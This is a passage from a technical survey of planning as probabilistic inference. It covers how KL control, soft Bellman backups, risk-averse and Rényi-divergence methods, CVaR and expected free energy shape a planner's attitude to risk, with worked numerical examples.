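### Does the correction cure optimism?

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state that their planner is risk-neutral only in the limit and risk-seeking otherwise. Some later papers omit this condition. These papers start from the variational free energy, which approximate Bayesian inference minimises, and treat each type of inference as a correction to it. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) rewrites the table of entropies in this form, with $\sum_t H(a_t|s_t)$ added for planning.

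Nuijten and colleagues write that this correction "prevents optimistic inference". *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) says that it penalises plans that rely on fortunate states and makes inference equivalent to maximising expected reward. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) credits it with "correct instrumental behavior".

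At a finite temperature these statements are too strong. The added term measures only the randomness of actions. It does not change the penalty for tilting the transitions, which was already in the free energy. At $\lambda=0.25$, the corrected and uncorrected planners both value the toss at 0.83 and assign a high probability to winning it. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* derives expected reward by treating the remaining terms as constant, but the divergence between planned and true transitions is constant only if the planner keeps the two equal. An appendix to the same paper notes that different temperatures correspond to different attitudes to risk, which agrees with the original theorem.

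The correction can even make the planner gamble more often. When the safe route gives a reward of 0.5, the uncorrected planner chooses the toss 98% of the time, and the corrected planner always chooses it.

The correction does remove the planner's pessimism about its own later actions, which can matter more than how it handles chance outcomes. Nuijten and colleagues tested an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The correction raised its success rate from 4% to 89%. They explain that the agent could not coordinate the sequence of steps without the correction.

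### Why fixed plans fail under noise

Marginal MAP comes closest to planning in the ranking, but its best solution is a fixed sequence of actions rather than a policy. The marginal MAP entropy equals the planning entropy minus $\sum_t I(s_t;a_t)$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much each action depends on the state. The best solution therefore makes every action independent of the state.

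Nuijten and de Vries illustrate the difference with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and the agent sees which one is open only when it arrives. A planner limited to fixed sequences evaluates "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" separately. If each passage is equally likely to be blocked and the goal pays 1, each sequence has an expected reward of 0.5, so the planner would choose a certain reward of 0.6 elsewhere. A policy can include "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which earns 1.

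Replanning after every step does not solve this problem. The agent would find the way through if it replanned at the obstacle, but it never gets there because the route looked bad when it first planned.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built an environment to expose the fault. An agent moves among six locations, one of which is the goal, and controls a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At setting 5, every move from a non-goal location takes the agent where it intends. The lower the setting, the more likely the move is to take the agent to the goal regardless of its choice, and at 0 it always does. Changing the knob, or trying to move while at the goal, sends the agent to a random other location. The agent is rewarded only for being at the goal on the last step, and the reward is 1 if the knob is at 5 and 0.33 if it is lower.

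The agent starts at the goal with the knob at 5. The best policy is to leave the knob alone, wait in some other location, and jump to the goal on the last move. The correct jump depends on where the agent is, so a fixed jump from a random non-goal location reaches the goal one time in five, for an expected reward of 0.2.

A marginal-MAP planner therefore spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0, so that any last move would work, and collected 0.33, although it replanned at every step. Planning inference kept the knob at 5 and collected 1. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13, since it also judges each plan by a single trajectory instead of adding up all the possible ones. (Nuijten and colleagues later added a hidden goal location to this environment to make their Reactivity Maze.)

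### Value belief propagation

In a small MDP, planning inference needs only one backward pass to compute values and one forward pass to compute the probability of reaching each state. Many practical problems have too many states for this. A network of 30 machines, each either working or broken, has about a billion states. Such a problem is "factored" if each variable depends on only a few others, as when a machine's condition depends on its neighbours.

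Loopy belief propagation is a standard approximation for inference in such networks. It keeps a separate distribution for each small group of variables and passes messages between overlapping groups until their distributions match on the variables they share. These local distributions need not be the marginals of any single distribution over the whole network. The method also approximates the total entropy by adding up the entropies of the groups and subtracting what it has counted twice.

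Value belief propagation (VBP) uses the same method with the planning entropy. Its backward messages carry values and its forward messages carry probabilities, so the forward messages indicate which states are likely enough to need an accurate value.

Dropping the action entropy completely makes some of the messages ill-defined, so VBP keeps a small fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The backward message then combines the exponentiated action values as

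$$\Big(\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/(\epsilon\lambda)}\Big)^{\epsilon}$$

(shown here for an unfactored problem). With $\epsilon=1$ this is the sum that marginal inference uses, and as $\epsilon$ approaches zero it becomes the maximum over actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues usually reduce $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 over the iterations, averaging old and new messages to keep the process stable. VBP may still fail to converge, or may converge to a poor solution.

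They also derive a simpler method that ignores the statistical dependence among variables that feed into the same transition or reward. In the risk-neutral limit, it becomes a linear program that an ordinary solver can handle. Its answer never falls below the true best expected reward, so search algorithms can use it as an upper bound. It is less accurate than VBP.

The amount of computation grows with the number of variables, and exponentially with the number of other variables that each one depends on. Nuijten and Lukashchuk call it misleading to express the amount of computation in terms of the number of variables, because the size of the state space matters so much. With only one variable, both accounts give an amount proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

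### Tests on synthetic and competition problems

To find out when the type of inference matters, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small factored problems with binary variables, two actions and four time steps. Each variable depended on two others, and the only reward was 1 if a particular variable ended in the right state. They varied the randomness by raising random transition tables to different powers, since a high power makes the most likely result nearly certain. They measured the resulting randomness with a normalised entropy, from 0 for deterministic dynamics to 1 for pure chance. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so they could check predicted values and first actions against the exact solution.

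When randomness was high, VBP outperformed every other type of inference on both measures, even where the others were exact and VBP was approximate. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than VBP when randomness was low, as the theory predicts, because they are equivalent to planning in deterministic problems, while VBP still has approximation errors. In nearly deterministic problems, marginal inference gave poor value estimates but still led to good actions, because its error was nearly constant.

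The second test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. Every method planned four or nine steps ahead, acted, and replanned, for 40 steps, and each score was averaged over 30 simulations. The strongest competing method was SOGBOFA-LC, an approximate marginal-MAP planner that had come second in the 2018 competition. VBP was competitive with the best methods in the four domains with normalised entropies below 0.05. Its clear gains over SOGBOFA-LC came in the two more random domains, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), though both entropies were below the levels at which VBP had dominated the synthetic problems.

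These experiments support the claim that planners should anticipate their own reactions, but they could not reveal the remaining appetite for risk. If the total reward is either 0 or 1 and the chance of success is $p$, the average exponentiated reward is

$$1+p\,\big(e^{1/\lambda}-1\big)$$

which increases with $p$ at every temperature. The policy with the highest certainty equivalent is then also the policy with the highest expected reward. The synthetic problems all have this form. In the knob environment the best policy earns the maximum for certain, so no gamble can tempt the planner away from it, and in the competition problems the planner ran very close to the risk-neutral limit.

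*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* compares VBP with ordinary belief propagation on three grid worlds whose layouts are partly hidden. The planning correction made little difference. The success rate rose from 51.9% to 54.5% on a frozen lake with holes, which is within the margin of error, and from 1.2% to 5.5% in a cave with pits and a monster. In the third world, where the agent can collect rocks of unknown quality, both planners walked straight to the exit. These agents mainly lacked information about the layout, which neither method gives them a reason to seek.

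### Inferring the policy itself

Another answer is to change what the planner infers. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the whole policy as the unknown. In the notation used here, each deterministic policy $\pi$ has weight $\exp(J(\pi)/\lambda)$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected reward under the true transitions. Tolpin sets the temperature $\lambda$ through the scale of the rewards.

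This averages the reward before exponentiating, so the policy with the highest expected reward gets the most weight at every temperature. That policy takes the safe route even when the route's reward is only 0.5.

Tolpin's agent, however, samples a policy from the posterior rather than simply picking that policy, so the number of policies that follow each route matters. The risky route fixes two fewer moves than the safe one, so 16 times as many deterministic policies follow it. When the safe route gives a reward of 0.5, the odds that the sampled policy takes the risky route are 2.2 to 1, exactly the same as under the soft Bellman backup.

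Tolpin shows that the two methods always agree on one-step choices but can differ when an agent may return to the same state. In one example, the agent can either end the episode with a reward of 1 or wait for no reward, with some chance of getting the same choice again. At $\lambda=1$, the sampled policy takes the reward with probability 73%, regardless of that chance. A planner with an entropy bonus assigns extra value to each return because it can act at random again. If waiting brings the choice back 90% of the time, this planner takes the reward on 22% of its visits.

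## How can a planner be made risk-averse?

Reversing two signs in the exponential backup turns a risk-seeking planner into a risk-averse one. KL control values a gamble at $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(X/\lambda)]$. The risk-averse planner values it at

$$\mathrm{CE}^-(X)=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-X/\lambda)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2\lambda}$$

Variance now lowers value by as much as it raised it before, and a lower $\lambda$ makes the planner more cautious. At $\lambda=0.25$, the coin toss is worth −0.83 instead of 0.83. If the planner still penalises exact moves, the odds of the risky route are 0.011 to 1, compared with 0.29 to 1 when the transitions are fixed and 8 to 1 under exact inference.

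Risk aversion also changes which rare outcomes dominate the valuation. At $\lambda=1$, the risk-averse planner values the earlier lottery ticket at 0.01 and the insurer's bet at −5.20, although both have a mean of 0.1, because it gives the rare disaster much more weight than the rare prize, which it almost ignores.

### Friendly and hostile nature

Each of these values is the solution of an optimisation over altered probabilities $q$:

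$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{X/\lambda}\big]=\max_q\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)\big\}$$

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-X/\lambda}\big]=\min_q\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)\big\}$$

To see why the second line holds, let $q^-$ be the distribution proportional to $P\,e^{-X/\lambda}$. The expression in braces then equals the left-hand side plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^-)$, which is smallest when $q=q^-$.

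In the first line, an imaginary helper changes the odds in the agent's favour, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per nat of change. In the second, an imaginary opponent changes them to hurt the agent, with the same penalty. *Tractable Optimism* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues) calls the two "angelic" and "demonic" nature. For the toss at $\lambda=0.25$, the opponent lowers the chance of a good result from one half to 0.0003. The expected reward is then −0.999, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.17 raises the value to −0.83.

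This hostile distribution is also the pessimistic model that Arriojas and colleagues built to cancel the optimism of exact inference. A planner that used their altered transitions without the reward correction would be risk-averse instead of risk-neutral.

The opponent can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the true model. When every action has only one possible result, there is nothing to reweight, so risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse planners all choose the same plan, as Bhole and colleagues point out.

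### Caution about the model

The opponent gives a second reason for caution, besides a dislike of variable rewards. If the agent's model may be wrong, planning against the worst nearby model protects it from the error. Robust control designs controllers on this principle. In its distributionally robust form, the designer gives the opponent a budget instead of a price:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\Big[\sum_t R\Big]$$

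By Lagrangian duality, each binding budget $\varepsilon$ corresponds to some multiplier $\lambda$. Bhole and colleagues therefore describe risk-averse control as a soft version of this problem, in which the designer fixes $\lambda$ in advance and accepts the resulting budget.

The budget is often easier to interpret. At $\lambda=4$ the opponent lowers the chance of a good toss from 0.5 to 0.38, a divergence of 0.03 nats. If an agent has seen 64 tosses, half of them good, its 95% confidence interval for that chance reaches down to about 0.38, so $\lambda=4$ suits that amount of evidence. After 640 tosses the interval would reach down only to 0.46, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx13$. Caution about the model should fade as data accumulate, but more data is no reason to reduce a dislike of variable rewards.

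A budget also copes better with changes of scale. With 0.03 nats, the opponent can lower the chance of winning to 0.38, so the toss is worth −0.24 times the stake, whatever the stake is. With a fixed penalty of $\lambda=4$ per nat, the toss is worth −0.12 when the stake is 1 and −7.25 when it is 10, because the opponent changes the odds more when more is at stake.

People are similarly cautious. In Ellsberg's experiments, they tended to avoid bets with unknown odds, even when expected utility favoured those bets. Ortega and Braun model this with a decision-maker who shifts its beliefs partway towards the worst case.

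### One setting for actions and another for chance

A planner should be optimistic about its own later choices, since it will make them, without being optimistic about the coin. This requires separate parameters. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give every node of a decision tree its own parameter $\beta$ and compute the node's value as

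$$V=\frac1\beta\log\sum_x p_0(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,[R(x)+V(x)]\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over the branches and $p_0$ is the default distribution. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the expression becomes the maximum over the branches. At $\beta = 0$ it is the average, and as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Standard game-playing algorithms are special cases. In backgammon, for example, a program takes the maximum at its own moves, the average at the dice rolls and the minimum at its opponent's moves.

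Ortega and Braun also interpret the size of $\beta$ as a number of samples. A positive $\beta$ resembles drawing several outcomes and keeping the best, while a negative one resembles keeping the worst. At $\lambda=0.25$, the pessimistic forecast for the toss is roughly equivalent to taking the worst result of 11 or 12 tosses.

For an MDP, two parameters are enough. In the framework of Bhole and colleagues, the weight on the transitions can also be negative, which makes the planner cautious. In rewards, with $\lambda$ as the price of changing the policy and $\kappa$ as the signed weight on the transitions, or tilt, the backup is

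$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[e^{\kappa V(s')}\big],\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

A positive $\kappa$ gives the agent a helper that can change the transitions, and a negative $\kappa$ gives it an opponent that can do the same. Either one incurs a penalty of $1/|\kappa|$ per nat of divergence from the true transitions, which stay in place when $\kappa=0$. Most of the planners so far correspond to particular settings of these two numbers. The table shows them applied to the two routes, with the same gamble as before and a reward of either 0.5 or −0.5 on the safe route. A planner that maximises expected reward should take the safe route when its reward is 0.5 and the gamble when it is −0.5.

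| Planner | Policy price $\lambda$ | Tilt $\kappa$ | Value of toss | Safe pays 0.5 | Safe pays −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 0.25 | 4 | 0.83 | Risky, 59 to 1 | Risky, 3,200 to 1 |
| Soft Bellman backup | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Risky, 2.2 to 1 | Risky, 118 to 1 |
| Risk-averse, with policy price | 0.25 | −4 | −0.83 | Safe, 13 to 1 | Risky, 4.3 to 1 |
| Planning inference | 0 | 4 | 0.83 | Risky | Risky |
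| Maximum expected reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safe | Risky |
| Risk-averse | 0 | −4 | −0.83 | Safe | Safe |
| Worst case | 0 | −∞ | −1 | Safe | Safe |

The risk-averse planner with a policy penalty gets both answers right only because two errors cancel: it undervalues the toss by 0.83 and penalizes the safe route by 0.69 for two extra moves. If it adopts each new policy as its default, the penalty disappears, but the planner still undervalues the toss. When the safe route has a reward of −0.5, the odds of choosing the toss over the safe route fall from 4.3 to 1.2 to 0.3, and after the third round the planner prefers a certain loss of 0.5 to a fair bet.

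### Keeping the equations linear

The two-parameter backup is linear only in the risk-seeking case $\kappa=1/\lambda$. However, a risk-averse planner can still have a linear backup if control and noise act through the same channels.

Van den Broek and colleagues showed this for path-integral control. Let $\lambda_0$ be the temperature at which noise and the real cost of effort match, and let $\lambda$ be the price that the opponent pays. The optimal cost is

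$$J=-\lambda'\log\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{-C/\lambda'}\big],\qquad \frac1{\lambda'}=\frac1{\lambda_0}-\frac1\lambda$$

where $C$ is the cost apart from effort and $\mathbb{E}_0$ averages over paths without control. The agent's effort shifts the noise favourably at a price of $\lambda_0$ per nat, and the opponent shifts it unfavourably at a price of $\lambda$. The difference between the reciprocals is the shift that remains. If $\lambda=\lambda_0$ the two cancel, and the optimal cost equals the ordinary expected cost of doing nothing, although the agent does steer.

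The conditions on noise and effort are the same as in the risk-neutral case, so a planner can still estimate its controls by simulating uncontrolled paths. Patil uses randomly generated paths in this way to compute a defence against the worst attack on a system's noise.

Risk aversion makes the agent give more weight to threats (regions it should avoid) relative to targets (regions where it should end up). Van den Broek and colleagues write the control as a weighted sum with one term per region. A region with final cost $c$ and probability $\ell$ of being reached without control has a weight proportional to $(e^{-c/\lambda'}-1)\,\ell$. With $\lambda_0=1$ and an equally likely target and threat whose costs are −3 and 3, a risk-neutral agent gives the target 20 times the weight of the threat. The weights are equal in size at $\lambda=1$, and at $\lambda=0.5$ the threat has 20 times the weight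 of the target.

Dvijotham and Todorov obtained the corresponding result for discrete states by changing the control cost of the LMDP from a KL divergence to a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\Big(\frac pq\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]$$

and it approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Their controller chooses the next-state distribution $u$ at a cost of $D_\alpha(P\,\|\,u)/\alpha$, which becomes the LMDP's KL cost as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Their attitude to risk has the same parameter: a positive $\alpha$ is risk-averse and a negative one risk-seeking. With this pairing, the quantity $\exp((1-\alpha)V)$ satisfies a linear Bellman equation at temperature 1, and the planner can still combine solutions to different tasks.

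They also describe the problem as a game. The controller chooses a distribution, an adversary sees it and replaces it with another, and the adversary pays $1/\alpha$ for each nat of difference. For the coin with costs of 0 and 3, which this controller can load, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Controller's chance of good outcome | Chance after the adversary's change | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
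| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.36 |

The controller biases the coin in the same way at every $\alpha$, because changing $\alpha$ changes the control cost along with the attitude to risk. Risk aversion changes only the value the controller assigns to the coin, which affects earlier decisions such as whether to approach the coin at all.

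Dvijotham and Todorov tested the family by simulating a point mass on noisy terrain with two hills, one slightly taller and the other broader. The cost was lower at greater heights, but a small push could knock the mass off the taller, steeper hill. The mass stayed mostly on the broad hill at $\alpha=0.1$, mostly on the tall one at $\alpha=-0.1$, and divided its time almost equally between them at $\alpha=0$.

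Ito and Kashima object in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* that all of this still assumes the controller can choose its transitions freely, which the gambler cannot do. The linear equation applies the same exponent to the agent's moves and to the toss, so making the planner more pessimistic about the toss also makes it more pessimistic about its own future moves.

### Measuring the distance to success differently

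Ito and Kashima avoid this assumption by using the Rényi divergence differently. Like Levine, they keep the true transitions in the plan $q_\pi$ and look for the policy that brings it closest to $p^*$, the posterior over successful futures. But they minimise the Rényi divergence $D_{1+\eta}(q_\pi\,\|\,p^*)$, for any $\eta$ above −1, instead of the KL divergence.

The coin example shows how the order of the Rényi divergence controls caution. A bad toss has a true probability of one half but a posterior probability of 0.0003, so the ratio $q_\pi/p^*$ is about 1,500 for a bad toss and 0.5 for a good one. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios. At $\eta=1$, the Rényi divergence averages the ratios themselves, and the bad toss accounts for nearly all of the total. A plan that risks an outcome rarely found among successes is therefore much farther from success under the Rényi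 divergence than under KL.

Ito and Kashima prove that minimising this divergence is equivalent to risk-sensitive control with a penalty on the policy. The resulting backup has the form given above with $\kappa=-\eta/\lambda$, so one number spans the range from KL control to strong aversion. At $\lambda=0.25$, with a safe reward of 1:

| $\eta$ | Value of toss | Odds of the risky route |
|---|---|---|
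| → −1 (exact inference) | 0.83 | 8 to 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.66 | 4.1 to 1 |
| → 0 (fixed transitions) | 0 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.66 | 0.021 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.83 | 0.011 to 1 |

The first row places the exact posterior policy at the risk-seeking end of this family.

The randomness of this risk-averse planner's optimal policy adds no risk. Under that policy, an action with a higher value is also more probable and incurs a larger policy penalty. The difference in penalty exactly cancels the difference in value, so every action has the same value after its penalty. Ito and Kashima conclude that in a deterministic system, the same policy is optimal at every $\eta$.

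A risk-averse agent can learn from experience using a version of soft actor-critic that trains its value networks on exponentiated values, whose averages can be estimated from samples without bias. In one experiment, ordinary and risk-averse agents learned to swing up a pendulum of length 1 and were then tested without retraining at lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. All the agents performed about equally well at the original length. On the longer pendulums, the more risk-averse agents lost less performance, and at $\eta=0.02$ the distribution of costs barely changed. The ordinary agent developed a second cluster of very high-cost episodes at length 1.5. These results fit the interpretation that risk aversion protects against a wrong model, although the experiment used one simple task and one selected policy for each setting.

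Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, prove the same equivalence for continuous time. Noise and control must again act through the same channels, and the order of the divergence also affects the cost of effort, which has to be $1/(1+\eta)$ times the cost that ordinary KL control would require. This limits how cautious the planner can be. If the real cost of effort matches the noise at $\lambda_0$, the posterior must have a temperature of $(1+\eta)\lambda_0$, and the strength of the aversion is

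$$\frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)\,\lambda_0}$$

which stays below $1/\lambda_0$ however large $\eta$ becomes.

### Learning a pessimistic model

An agent can also learn the opponent explicitly. The risk-sensitive variational actor-critic of Granados and colleagues does so in four steps, which it repeats:

1. It trains neural networks on past experience to predict the next state and the reward.
2. It trains a second, tilted copy of these networks. A risk-seeking agent's copy favours high values and a risk-averse agent's copy favours low ones, with a penalty for diverging from the original predictions.
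3. It generates imaginary experience from the tilted copy and adjusts each reward by the corresponding penalty.
4. It improves the policy on this experience with a standard actor-critic algorithm.

Because the copy includes the reward network, the agent also responds to randomness in the rewards themselves, which earlier inference methods treated as fixed. However, the approximation makes a risk-averse agent overestimate the value of a given policy. The true value is a minimum over all possible opponents, but a network that outputs Gaussian predictions can represent only some of them, so the strongest opponent it can represent is too weak.

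An example from Granados and colleagues shows how $\lambda$ changes the choice of action. The first action gives a reward of 1 for certain, the second gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the third gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The mean rewards are 1, 2 and 1. A risk-seeking agent chooses the third action when $\lambda$ is below about 5.3, and a risk-averse agent chooses the first when $\lambda$ is below about 1.6. Above its threshold, each agent chooses the second action, which has the highest mean.

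In a grid world with a cliff, where the agent sometimes moves in an unintended direction, the risk-seeking agent took the shortest path and occasionally fell. The risk-averse agent kept away from the cliff entirely, and ordinary Q-learning found a path between the two.

A continuous task showed more clearly how much reward a cautious agent gives up. The agent started in the middle of a square 14 units wide and had to leave through the bottom edge. The reward for leaving rose from 0 at the centre of that edge to 100 at its corners, but leaving through a side gave −100. With $\lambda=2$, the risk-seeking agent headed for the corners, while the risk-averse agent mostly left within 2.8 units of the centre, where the reward is at most 40. A nearly risk-neutral agent, with $\lambda=100$, usually left somewhere in between. The risk-averse agent was so cautious because, at $\lambda=2$, even a 1%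 chance of receiving −100 lowers the value of an otherwise excellent exit to about −91.

Granados and colleagues also trained agents on three simulated robots: a pendulum on a cart, a running cheetah and a swimmer. In part of each track, they added noise to the reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The noise doesn't change the average reward, so avoiding it is a sign of risk aversion rather than better planning. Over ten runs per task, their agents learned to avoid the noisy region and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. One of those methods, mean-variance policy iteration, also avoided the noise on all three tasks.

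### When caution goes too far

At $\lambda=0.25$, the risk-averse planner accepts a bet that wins or loses 1 only if the chance of winning is at least 98.2%, while the risk-seeking planner accepts it at 1.8%. When rewards are bounded, the risk-averse planner can undervalue a gamble only by a limited amount, because it never values a gamble below its worst outcome.

Unbounded costs have no such floor. Take again the agent that pays the square of a random position with mean 2 and variance 1, for an expected cost of 5. For mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the risk-averse cost is

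$$\frac{\mu^2}{1-2\sigma^2/\lambda}-\frac\lambda2\log\Big(1-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}\Big)$$

| $\lambda$ | Risk-averse cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 13.6 |
| 2.5 | 22.0 |
| 2.1 | 87 |
| 2 or less | infinite |

At $\lambda=4$ the opponent moves the mean from 2 to 4 and doubles the variance. As $\lambda$ falls towards 2, the opponent moves the agent farther out. The damage and the KL penalty both grow with the square of the distance, but at $\lambda=2$ the penalty is no longer large enough to limit how far the opponent moves the agent.

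The planner makes worse decisions well before $\lambda$ falls to 2, where every plan has an infinite cost and the planner cannot rank them. If shifting the mean by $c$ again costs $c^2$, the risk-averse planner at $\lambda=4$ shifts it by 1.33 instead of the ideal 1, which raises the expected total cost from 3 to 3.22. Close to $\lambda=2$, it shifts the mean almost to zero. This shift costs nearly 4 and lowers the rest of the expected cost by about 4, so the expected total is back near 5, the cost of doing nothing.

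When the agent can respond to noise as it arrives, the breakdown also depends on the horizon. For a system with unit noise, unit effort cost and a final cost of $x^2/2$, the formula of van den Broek and colleagues gives the control with time $\tau$ remaining as

$$u=-\frac{x}{1+\tau\,(1-1/\lambda)}$$

A risk-neutral agent steers gently at first and harder as the deadline approaches. At $\lambda=1$ the strength of the correction is constant. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is twice that strength with half a unit of time left, ten times with 0.9 units left, and infinite with one unit left. No finite solution exists for longer horizons. A cautious controller could therefore pass tests on short tasks and fail on a longer one. This problem cannot arise while $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda_0$, which is 1 here, and the continuous-time Rényi method of Kataoka and colleagues always meets this condition.

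Van den Broek and colleagues show that if costs are bounded, an agent stops steering as its risk aversion grows without limit, because it expects the noise to follow the worst possible path whatever it does.

Learning algorithms have problems sooner, because they exponentiate values that may be large. In Ito and Kashima's pendulum experiments, training failed whenever $\eta$ was above 0.03 or below −0.03. They note that the workable range depends on the scale of the costs and that other methods based on exponential utility share the problem. A designer has to find an $\eta$ large enough in magnitude to affect the planner's behavior but small enough for training to succeed, and retune it if the rewards or the horizon change.

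### Averaging the worst cases

Other measures of risk avoid the exponential. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the worst end. For the agent with the quadratic cost, the average cost is 8.2 over the worst half of cases, 14.3 over the worst tenth and 21.9 over the worst hundredth. It is finite for any fraction. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies CVaR by ten, so the plan doesn't change.

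CVaR also has an imaginary opponent, but for the worst tenth of cases, this one can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most ten. It can make rare disasters ten times as likely but never certain, which keeps the planner's response to them moderate. The insurer's bet is worth −0.8 by this measure, compared with −5.20 under the exponential at $\lambda=1$. The designer's choice of fraction is also easier to explain, because "the worst tenth of cases" means the same thing in every problem.

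The disadvantage of CVaR is that applying it step by step can give a different value from applying it to the total reward. Suppose an agent faces two fair tosses, each for a win or loss of 1, and cares about the average of the worst half of cases. The total is −2 a quarter of the time, 0 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the worst half averages −1. A planner that works backwards values the second toss at −1, adds that to each result of the first, and takes the worst half again, which gives −2. The exponential measure gives −0.25 either way at $\lambda=4$. To optimise the CVaR of the total, a planner generally has to keep track of more than the current state, such as the reward collected so far, which makes the problem larger.

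## Does valuing information make a planner avoid bad gambles?

Valuing information helps a planner avoid a gamble if the agent can first find out how the gamble will end. It does not help with a coin toss, because nothing the agent can observe beforehand reveals how the coin will land. In several papers from 2025 and 2026, agents that value information also took safer routes that avoided dangerous randomness, but probably not because they valued information.

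These papers belong to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception, learning and action all minimise variational free energy. An active-inference planner scores each plan by its expected free energy (EFE), which combines progress towards a goal with the value of what the agent might learn.

### What expected free energy measures

Suppose that a plan $a$ leads to future states $s$ and observations $o$, and that $\theta$ stands for fixed facts about the environment that the agent does not know, such as which of two rooms contains a reward. The agent's goals take the form of a preferred distribution $\hat p(s)$, usually proportional to $e^{R(s)/\lambda}$. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues define the EFE of the plan as

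$$G(a)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s|a)\,\|\,\hat p(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H[q(o|s,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta|o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta|s)\big)\big]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

and the planner looks for plans that make it small.

Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even to someone who knew the state and $\theta$. It is high in fog or with a faulty sensor. Novelty measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about $\theta$. It enters with a minus sign, so the planner favours plans from which the agent expects to learn about $\theta$.

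"Risk" is a misleading name. It means the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, and has little to do with how variable they are. Substituting the exponentiated reward for $\hat p$ gives

$$\lambda\times\text{risk}=-\,\mathbb{E}_q[R]-\lambda H[q(s|a)]+\text{constant}$$

A plan can therefore lower its risk in two ways, by earning more reward on average or by having more varied outcomes. At $\lambda=1$, for example, rewards of 1 and −1 give a preferred distribution in which the agent wins 88% of the time. A gamble with those odds has zero risk, while a sure win has a risk of 0.13 nats. A planner that minimized only risk would turn down the sure win for any gamble with a winning chance between about 69% and 100%. At $\lambda=0.25$ the preferred chance of winning is 99.97%, and this preference for gambles almost disappears.

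### Epistemic priors

Planners used to compute the EFE with special procedures, such as scoring every possible action sequence or searching a tree of future observations. Nuijten and colleagues prove that ordinary variational inference can do the job if the model contains three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors:

$$\tilde p(a)\propto e^{H[q(s|a)]},\qquad \tilde p(s)\propto e^{-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta|s)}H[q(o|s,\theta)]},\qquad \tilde p(o,s)\propto e^{\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta|o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta|s))}$$

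The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. The free energy of a model with preferences already contains the expected reward, along with the divergence of the plan from the agent's predictive model $p$. The logarithms of the three factors supply the missing outcome entropy, ambiguity and novelty, so the total becomes

$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(a)}\big[G(a)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\text{constant}$$

The KL term is called complexity. (The last term is a true constant only for unnormalised factors, since their normalising sums also depend on $q$.)

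These priors are strange because they depend on the posterior the planner is trying to find. The action factor $\tilde p(a)$ is the important one for gambling because it makes a plan more probable when its results are harder to predict. Nuijten and colleagues interpret this as a preference for flexibility, which keeps several futures open. But a coin toss also has several possible futures, and the agent cannot choose among them.

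*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* makes the signs easier to see. There Nuijten and colleagues rewrite the three factors as entropies added to the free energy:

$$\sum_t\Big(2H(o_t|s_t,\theta)-H(o_t|s_t)-H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

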